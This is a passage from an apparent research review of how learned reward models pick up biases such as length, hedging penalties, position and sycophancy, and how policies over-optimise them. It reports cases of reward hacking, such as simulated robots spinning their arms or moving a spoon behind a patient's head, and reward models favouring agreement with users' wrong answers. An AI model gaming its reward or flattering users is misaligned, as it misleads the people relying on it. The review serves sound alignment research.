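Fein and colleagues tested hedging by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. When the same wrong answer appeared with and without the hedge, the models usually scored the direct version higher, although hedging is more appropriate when an answer is wrong.

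Deleting one direction for uncertainty reduced the average penalty on hedging to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. After the deletion, on questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. On questions it got wrong, the range was 13% to 61%, and the figure was nearly always lower than for the questions it got right. The representation therefore held some information about whether the answer was reliable, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden.

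The same remedy can remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the confidence level in the highest-scoring version correlated with the model's actual accuracy. Deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model.

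Nobody has established why reward models penalise hedging. Labellers may prefer confident answers, or hedged answers may usually be the worse ones in the data. In the second case, the penalty reflects a contrast in the data and is misplaced when the hedged answer is right.

Position bias is less likely to come from training contrasts. Moving the correct answer among the options in a multiple-choice question changed the accuracy of every reward model tested. Reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, but language models are known to favour answers in certain positions, so the bias may come from the base model. Deleting the position directions reduced DeBERTa's spread in accuracy on mathematics questions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the spread for the Llama-based Skywork model barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. Fein and colleagues class position with length and uncertainty as biases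 that a linear correction can reduce, but the evidence is weakest for position.

### Agreement with the user

The same treatment did not fix sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then gave the user's wrong answer the highest score 24% to 63% of the time. AllenAI's model, which was among the best at mathematics, did so 58% of the time.

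Deleting a direction for agreement often reduced these errors, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On one question set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model accepted wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the deletion and 16.0% after it. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Deletion increased the errors in AllenAI's model on mathematics questions.

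This failure is expected, because a single direction for agreement can't separate good suggestions from bad ones. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the right response to it depends on what else the model can tell about the question. This makes sycophancy harder to correct than length. But we can infer little from this about where the bias comes from, since either labellers' preference for agreement or an accidental contrast in the data could produce it.

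The comparison with humans in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study is also ambiguous. Their reward models chose sycophantic rewrites somewhat less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs. The similar overall rates therefore don't mean that the models and people chose sycophantic rewrites in the same cases.

### Who wrote the response

Preference datasets often contain responses from several language models. If one model usually wins, a reward model can predict the labels by recognising its style. Fein and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. For each language model, they correlated the rewards with how probable the responses were under it relative to the other nine. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

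They interpret these correlations as a preference for familiar styles, but the results don't fit well with a preference for recognised authors. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the DeBERTa model, which appeared before Qwen2.5 and can't have learned its style from training pairs. The reward models don't clearly favour text typical of their own base models either. The correlation for text typical of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.19 in the Skywork model built on it and 0.17 in the one built on Qwen3 8B. Text typical of a capable model may simply be better, and the test did not hold quality constant.

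The paper groups style with sycophancy as a bias that resists linear correction, but its measurements support this more strongly for sycophancy. After the researchers removed one direction, a linear classifier's ability to detect style fell in all five models, to near chance in four.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide stronger evidence about authorship because they knew which model had written each response. They used two datasets in which people from varied backgrounds chatted with language models and judged the replies. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs, and the replies to a user's opening message came from a pool of 21 language models. They also used the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 137,000 pairs, with all responses written by one model.

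On each dataset they trained the same reward model 25 times, on different subsets. Each user's pairs appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other five. For every pair, they could then compare the average probability $p$ that the reward models gave to the user's actual choice with and without the pair in training. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in the training set}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

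If $p$ averages 0.95 when the pair is in the training set and 0.93 when it is not, CM is 0.02, and the model could have predicted the choice from other pairs. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.40, CM is 0.55, and the model got the pair right only by memorising it.

The researchers then fitted a small network to predict these quantities from 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and compliance, together with information about the users and the models. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote each response. The reward models consistently scored some language models' responses above others'. When a usually favoured model lost a comparison, the reward models predicted the result much less accurately if that pair had been held out of training, so they had to memorise such results.

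This is close to what the contrasts-only view predicts, since the author's identity separated winners from losers and the reward models used it. But the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models also agreed closely with the users' own ranking, with a Kendall correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. Some language models do write better replies, so a reward model that measured quality perfectly would also rank them consistently and give a low probability to a good model losing. The result also shows that the reward models relied on the author's usual standard when a particular reply fell short of it. A cleaner test would check whether reward models trained on Community Alignment, where authorship never differs within a pair, rely on authorship less when they score PRISM's responses.

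### Which pairs a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues found more memorisation in pairs where people strongly preferred one response, although memorisation would be most useful for close or unusual comparisons that no general rule can settle. The stronger the preference, the better the reward models fitted the pair in training, yet in PRISM the strength of the preference made little difference to their predictions on held-out pairs, except at the extremes. The researchers call the strong-preference pairs easy, but they were easy for the people who judged them, not necessarily for the models. If the models had learned what made one response so much better, they should also have predicted strong preferences well for users they had never seen. Their failure to do so counts against the target-value view, at least for models of this size, although a strong preference can also reflect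 one user's taste.

Part of the effect in PRISM may come from the training objective. The researchers added a loss term that depends on how far apart the user rated the two responses, so preference strength directly influenced training. Community Alignment has no such ratings, so they estimated preference strength from prompts that several users had answered. The same pattern appeared in that dataset.

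The reward models also relied too heavily on length and compliance. They predicted held-out choices well when the winning response was longer or more complex, or did what the user asked. When the winning response was short or a refusal, they more often had to memorise the pair. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some with one-word winning responses. The models learned these exceptions one at a time and still favoured longer and more compliant responses in new pairs.

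Some of those exceptions may be noise. If a user prefers a curt reply for no reason that others share, even an ideal reward model could predict that choice only by memorising it. The study measures how well the reward models predict individual users' choices, so its results don't distinguish a short response that was better from one that happened to suit somebody. The evidence that the models apply a rule too widely is stronger than the evidence that they can't represent quality at all.

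The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and trained a number of parameters equal to about 2% of its total. In a reduced version of the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B memorised slightly more, and its results for individual pairs correlated strongly with those of the 1B model. Many developers use much larger base models, which neither experiment tested. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data to make memorisation visible, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. Reward models trained on each pair only once probably memorise fewer exceptions, but they could still learn the rules about length and compliance, because thousands of pairs reinforce those rules within a single pass.

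## How reward models fare on new inputs and under optimisation

A biased reward model can still do well on ordinary test pairs if the better response usually has the features it favours. Newer benchmarks are designed to separate those features from quality, and the best reward models have had encouraging results on them, but training a policy against a reward model is a harder test.

### What the benchmarks hold constant

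Many preference benchmarks pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising better writing. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4o write both responses to most prompts. For general questions, they had it insert a factual error into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. In one example, the wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat differs from the correct one only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct explanation 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

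Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one. A pair is easy if the correct response is more elaborate, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response is more elaborate. In the hardest chat comparisons, correct responses average 40 tokens and wrong ones average 489.

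*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does less to control style but uses mostly new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. One part adds a precise instruction to the prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u", and only one response obeys it. Another, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well here if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

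*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both benchmarks for the Skywork-V2 family and earlier models. The last row gives results for an experimental version that was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork series, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
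| First Skywork series, Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, extended data | 86.5% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The older Gemma-based model could often tell right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched, but its accuracy fell below chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes similar drops and attributes them to a fundamental limitation of models that return a single score. The Skywork-V2 results count against this explanation. These models also return a single score and learned from comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, yet with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 49.3% in the first series to 86.5% in the second. The most likely cause is the training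 data, which grew from about 80,000 pairs to 26 million curated ones.

The choice of base model still affected performance after training on 26 million pairs. The Qwen-based and Llama-based Skywork-V2 models are the same size and were trained on the same pairs, but their scores on hard pairs differ by 16.4 points. Malik and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics, where reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better than those built on Llama models ten times as large. Both results fit the view that reward models extend the contrasts in their data using what the base model already represents.

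These scores are the best evidence that reward models can learn something close to correctness from comparisons, though they may overstate it. Many of RM-Bench's prompts come from public datasets, and Skywork-V2's training pairs come from more than 40 public collections, so the two could overlap. A high score also doesn't rule out a bias in other material. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model handles RM-Bench's long correct answers well, but it did worse when Fein and colleagues lengthened correct mathematics solutions. Pairs labelled with a winner and a loser never show that two answers are equally good, and on Ties the extended version scored 83.9, below the 88.3 of an older model with a lower average score.

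Skywork-V2 led the open reward models on seven benchmarks when it appeared in July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 test subjects and marks the benchmark as unsaturated. Researchers still use RM-Bench, for instance in *RightDiff* (2026), published in November. The newer *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends testing to mixed text and images but doesn't replace the text benchmarks.

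### Rewriting the responses

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations resemble everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are more adversarial, such as pasting the rejected program after the chosen one, where it never runs. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy fell substantially across model types and sizes. Of the seven models that return scores, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

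The mathematics pairs show how a benchmark can reward a surface cue. In every pair, the correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong solution gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so much of the apparent skill came from formatting. The score must also have depended on something in the solutions themselves, because accuracy stayed well above chance even though the wrong solution now had the box.

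Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models. One of them learned in the standard way. For another, they added a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase got different scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is a human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
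|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also reduced the losses from other alterations, which in chat fell from an average of 15.9 points to 8.3. The penalised model lost some accuracy on the original pairs. Even so, when the researchers used the reward models to choose among 64 responses or to train a policy, a language model judge preferred its results in up to 59% of cases.

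Because these models learned from ratings, their fragility can't result from learning from comparisons. The standard model lost 5 to 12 points under paraphrase alone, a range that includes the 6.5 points that Razin and colleagues' comparison-trained models lost. Models may still learn more about quality from ratings than from comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on responses from the same source, and the models trained on ratings did much better. But the comparison data left out pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters found the two methods about equal.

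### Taking away the question

Score shifts that depend only on the prompt don't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, but shifts that depend only on the response do. If each pair of responses appears with just one prompt, a reward model can in principle fit every label using only the responses.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, looked for this behaviour in a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took pairs of responses from its training data and replaced their prompts with others from the same dataset. The score gaps between the paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

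They then split each gap into a part that stays the same across prompts and a part that changes with the prompt. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the gap between two responses when the prompt is $x$, the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the average is over prompts that could have produced the two responses. Suppose the gap is 3, 2 and 1 for three equally likely prompts. Then the prompt-free gap is 2, and the parts that depend on the prompt are 1, 0 and −1. Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and postpone the others, and they report better generalisation as a result.

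A large prompt-free gap can be correct, since fluent prose is better than gibberish for nearly any prompt. Swapping in an unrelated prompt also makes both responses irrelevant, and it is unclear how large the gap between them should then be. The precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2 is a fairer test, because the right choice depends on an instruction in the prompt. None of the trained reward models among Malik and colleagues' top entries scored above 45% on it. The extended Skywork-V2 model reached 67.8%, so reward models commonly neglect the prompt, but better training can reduce this.

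Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they removed the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%. From this and related tests, they conclude that reward models' scores reflect a solution's coherence rather than its correctness.

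The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A written solution often repeats the numbers in the question, so a competent marker could often spot errors without seeing the question. The scores changed most when the researchers kept the question but altered its numbers, as they should, because the solution then no longer answers the question. These reward models learned from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, so the result provides little evidence about reward models trained on comparisons.

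### Why optimisation is a harder test

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the policy can learn to produce it constantly, even if it was rare in the training pairs.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) measures the harm from an inaccurate reward model by regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. It proves that if the data cover all behaviour, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of average error, there are data distributions for which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret.

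Suppose, for example, that a language model's ordinary responses are all worth 0, but one response in a million is harmful and worth −9. A reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the harmful one a score of 1. Its average error is a hundred-thousandth of a point. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the harmful response rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. It then makes up 99.8% of the policy's output, and the policy's average value is about −9. In practice, training may never sample so rare a response, so the theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

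### Accurate rewards that trained bad robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced failures of this kind in simulated robots. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers generated behaviour of varying quality, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

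| Task | Reward model accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues checked whether poor reinforcement learning had caused the low success rates, and found that the policies had done what the learned reward favoured. In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one. On the reaching task, it averaged 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the successful one.

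A robot trained to feed a patient moved its spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Let $d$ be the spoon's position on a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward should be highest when the distance $|d|$ is zero. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where $d$ and $|d|$ are equal, so a reward of $-d$ ranked them just as well as $-|d|$. At $d = 5$, both rewards are −5. At $d = -5$, the correct reward is still −5, but the learned reward is +5, higher than the 0 it gives when the spoon reaches the mouth. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input didn't help, because the model had used a relevant feature incorrectly.

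Irrelevant features did cause problems in the reaching task. High joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This had little effect on accuracy on the test pairs. But the policy could reach speeds far beyond any in those pairs, so it folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant features improved the policy greatly but test accuracy only slightly.

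Changes to the labels and inputs could also ruin a policy without lowering test accuracy much. When Tien and colleagues made the labels noisy, accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce a worse policy than a model with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. When the feeding robot's reward model got no information about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. Adding a penalty for straying from the reward model's training data made performance even worse, because the policy also exploited the penalty.

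These experiments strongly support the view that a reward model can learn the contrasts in its data without learning the target value. But the reward models were small networks that started from random weights, so they lacked the concepts a pretrained model might supply. Results on the itch-scratching task suggest that such concepts could matter a lot. More data, a larger network and cleaner inputs all failed to produce a working reward, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The model could learn from the comparisons to use this concept once it was supplied, but could not learn the concept itself from positions and forces.

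Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, created similar failures in simple grid worlds. In one set of tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water coincides with reaching the goal in successful runs. Some reward models learned to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. With standard training, whether a reward model learned the real goal depended on the random seed. Reward models learned the wrong goal less often when the training examples were more informative and were all ranked in a single order, although the statistical evidence for this was modest.

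### Over-optimising language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a policy trained against a smaller model, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score by the formula

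$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. The gold model may have had biases of its own, so the experiment measures departure from a simulated judge's preferences, not from quality itself.

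Selecting the best of a few responses puts much less optimisation pressure on a reward model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the Skywork-V2 models on five sets of difficult questions and found that, with one exception, selection kept improving as the number of candidates grew. At these numbers of candidates, reward models that were more accurate on fixed examples also tended to be more useful for selection.

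Benchmark accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO using 17 reward models. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before PPO, and around 60 after PPO with reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But it did much worse if the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts, even if that reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark.

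Nobody has established why the shared base model matters. A reward model may extrapolate more reliably to text from a policy that resembles its own base model. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a policy learns better when the reward model's scores vary more across the policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this variation. Some errors may even help, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies imperfect rewards in a way that allows for this.

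*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used GPT-4 to identify responses that had gained reward by exploiting a fault. In the reward model's hidden representation, these responses lay much further from the starting policy's responses than normal ones did. This fits the idea that optimisation finds errors far from familiar text. However, the researchers had designed this reward model to filter out information unrelated to preference, so the separation may be less clear in ordinary models.

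### What failure under optimisation implies

It is tempting to infer from such failures that a reward model has learned only contrasts. But even a model that represents the target value will disappoint under selection if its scores contain random error. Suppose a response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero and equal variance. The expected true value of a response with score $s$ is then

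$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\; s = \frac{s}{2}$$

A response that scores 4 above average is, on average, only 2 above average in value, because high scores tend to reflect both real merit and errors that raised the score. Selecting for higher scores therefore improves value by only half the gain in score, but it still leads to better responses.

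If the reward model has learned a wrong direction, selecting responses with high scores can lower the true value. Suppose quality and jargon vary independently across responses, each with variance 1. The true value is quality minus jargon, but the reward model's score is quality plus twice the jargon, because jargon was correlated with expertise in its training pairs. The covariance of score and value is $1 - 2 = -1$, and the variance of the score is 5. A response that scores 5 above average is therefore expected to be 1 below average in value, and stronger selection lowers the expected value further.

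With rare but very large errors, by contrast, a very high score can indicate less value than a moderate one. In the Gaussian example with both variances equal to 1, suppose one response in 10,000 has an error of exactly 10. A score of 4 still indicates an expected value of about 2, but a response that scores 10 is almost certainly one of the rare ones, so its expected value is about 0 instead of 5. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. If errors are independent of value and have heavier tails than the value does, the expected value of the selected responses eventually returns to average as selection gets stronger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a penalty on drift doesn't reliably prevent this, though the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors.

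A disappointing gain is thus weak evidence for the contrasts-only view. A fall in true value below its starting level is stronger evidence, particularly if the decline follows a direction that the training pairs didn't test. The robot experiments come closest to this. The feeding and reaching policies optimised $-d$ and joint speed rather than exploiting random errors, and the training data explain both mistakes.

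The language model results are harder to classify. Gao and colleagues' curve rises and then falls, which independent Gaussian error can't fully explain, because true value would then keep rising with the score. The curve is consistent with a wrongly learned direction that dominates once the policy has made the easier improvements. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a peak and then a return towards the starting level. In the newer best-of-N results, choosing among more candidates still helps, which looks more like value plus modest error. Malik and colleagues' PPO results would not reveal a later decline, because they report only the best checkpoint from each set of runs.

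## What happens when the pairs or the labels are changed

If a reward model learns contrasts, changing the contrasts in its training pairs should change what it favours. Retraining on altered pairs tests this more directly than examining a finished reward model, because researchers can change one thing about the data while keeping the base model and training method fixed.

### Pairs that differ by one heading

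In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that had different numbers of sections with bold headings. They used these pairs to train Llama 3.2 3B with Direct Preference Optimization, so the reward was implicit, computed from the language model's own probabilities. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate responses with three sections.

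| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Preference pairs | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| Reversed pairs | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairs with no difference | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses moved it towards three sections, but training it to prefer three sections to two made it write far more than three, until nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost none, so the contrast caused the change. A labeller who thought three sections ideal would have chosen the same responses as one who wanted as many as possible, so the pairs favour more sections without setting a limit. Some of the excess may come from how strongly training changed the policy, since Direct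 Preference Optimization trains the policy and its implicit reward together.

### Learning quality from two weak models

If a model learns from the difference between paired responses, it might improve even when neither response is good. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They always labeled the larger model's response as better, without having anyone judge the responses. Tülu's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the Tülu developers' original preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

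The chosen responses were weak on average but not in every subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's improvement to 42.6 could simply reflect good examples. Pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models are a better test. The larger model averaged 45.8, yet the student still improved to 59.3, and its average gain is still about 1.4 points without MATH. In the strictest test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen response was better than what it could already produce. Its average rose by 0.4 points, and fell by 0.7 when the researchers reversed the pairs. Differences between responses can therefore improve a model beyond its examples, but the effect was small in the strictest test.

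Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the true weights, so that a higher $\alpha$ means better accuracy. The better teacher has $\alpha_c$, the worse teacher $\alpha_r$ and the student $\alpha_0$. With suitable training settings and enough dimensions, training on the difference between the teachers' answers improves the student if

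$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

where each $e$ is the part of a classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, that is perpendicular to the true weights, in other words its error. The left side is positive however poor both teachers are. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero.

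Shared errors can reverse the result. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.9, the left side is only 0.038. If the student's error had a cosine of just over 0.1 with the better teacher's error and zero with the worse teacher's, the gain would disappear. Language models trained on similar text probably do share errors, such as a bias toward long answers. With real models, preferring responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter version made the student worse, perhaps because training lowered the probability of both responses when both were much better than the student's own.

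These results show that differences alone can indicate quality, which we would not expect on a strict contrasts-only view. They fit the third position well. Training the student to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to those of the 1-billion-parameter version raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the 3B model itself scored only 75.7%. The student presumably made better use of abilities it already had.

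### Pairs that separate length from content

Researchers can also construct pairs to break an unwanted association. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) did this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response was preferred and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the responses. Some rewrites kept the content and changed the length, for instance by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length and changed the content, for instance by removing detail or substituting information.

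When a reference reward model preferred a long response A to a shorter response B, the researchers rewrote A to match B's length. They counted the pair as length-biased if most rewrites reversed the preference, and 47% of pairs met this test. They then created two training pairs, one in which B beats the shortened A and one in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The second pair resembles hard negatives in contrastive learning because the obvious cue, in this case length, no longer identifies the winner.

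The label for the first kind of pair relies on the reference model judging correctly once the lengths match. No person confirmed that B was better. If shortening A removed something useful or made it awkward to read, the new label may be wrong.

The researchers trained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on about 412,000 such pairs. In one version they retrained the whole network, and in another they trained only low-rank matrices added to it and left the reward head frozen. The first row of the table covers real user votes from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a clearly shorter response.

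| Test | Chance | Before | Whole network retrained | Low-rank training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, shorter response preferred | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% | 24.8% |
| RewardBench, chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 50% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 50% | 33.4% | 52.9% | 33.2% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 50% | 42.0% | 49.5% | 42.7% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% | 36.1% |

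Kim and colleagues' method reduced length bias, which is good evidence that changing the contrasts can change what a reward model favours. They also conclude that it did not harm general performance, but the original model had little general performance to lose. After retraining, the first five scores are all within three points of chance, so the original model's high score on chat and low score on safety may both have come largely from length. Factuality is the exception, and its improvement suggests that the model learned something about accuracy from the pairs with altered content.

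The low-rank version learned from the same pairs but kept its bias. Training on new contrasts therefore doesn't guarantee a new preference, because the result also depends on which parts of the network training can change.

Results for policies were better than these accuracies suggest. On AlpacaEval, which compares a policy's answers with another model's, a policy trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of the time, and one trained with the retrained model won 32.6% with answers about 45% shorter. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with ODIN, a reward model that scores length separately, wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3% of the time. However, Lamparth and colleagues point out that the ODIN policy did worse than its own starting model, so its training may have failed. They also note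 that the Chatbot Arena test includes only cases where the shorter response should win, so it can't detect a model that has started to favour short answers too much.

### Using altered responses to weight the pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use altered responses as a test during training, without adding them to the training pairs. Simple rules change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of each chosen response while trying to preserve its content. As training proceeds, the method measures how much these changes affect the score gap. It gives each original pair the weight

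$$v = \max\big(0.1,\; 1 - s\big)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the gap plus a penalty for the share of rewrites that reverse the preference. A pair whose result depends heavily on style gets a low weight, but the method never discards it.

The researchers trained reward models on the human preferences in HelpSteer3. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model built on Qwen3 4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3 8B. Overall accuracy rose by 4.1 and 2.0 points, respectively. The responses and labels were the same as in standard training, so some of the models' dependence on style came from how much influence each pair had.

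Calculating the weights once before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%. Recalculating them more often steadily improved accuracy. Whether the model learns a shortcut from a pair therefore depends on both the pair's features and what the model has learned so far. Reweighting still can't add a contrast that the data lack. An accuracy of 50% is also only chance, far below the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model's accuracy on the same pairs.

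### Labels that say why a response won

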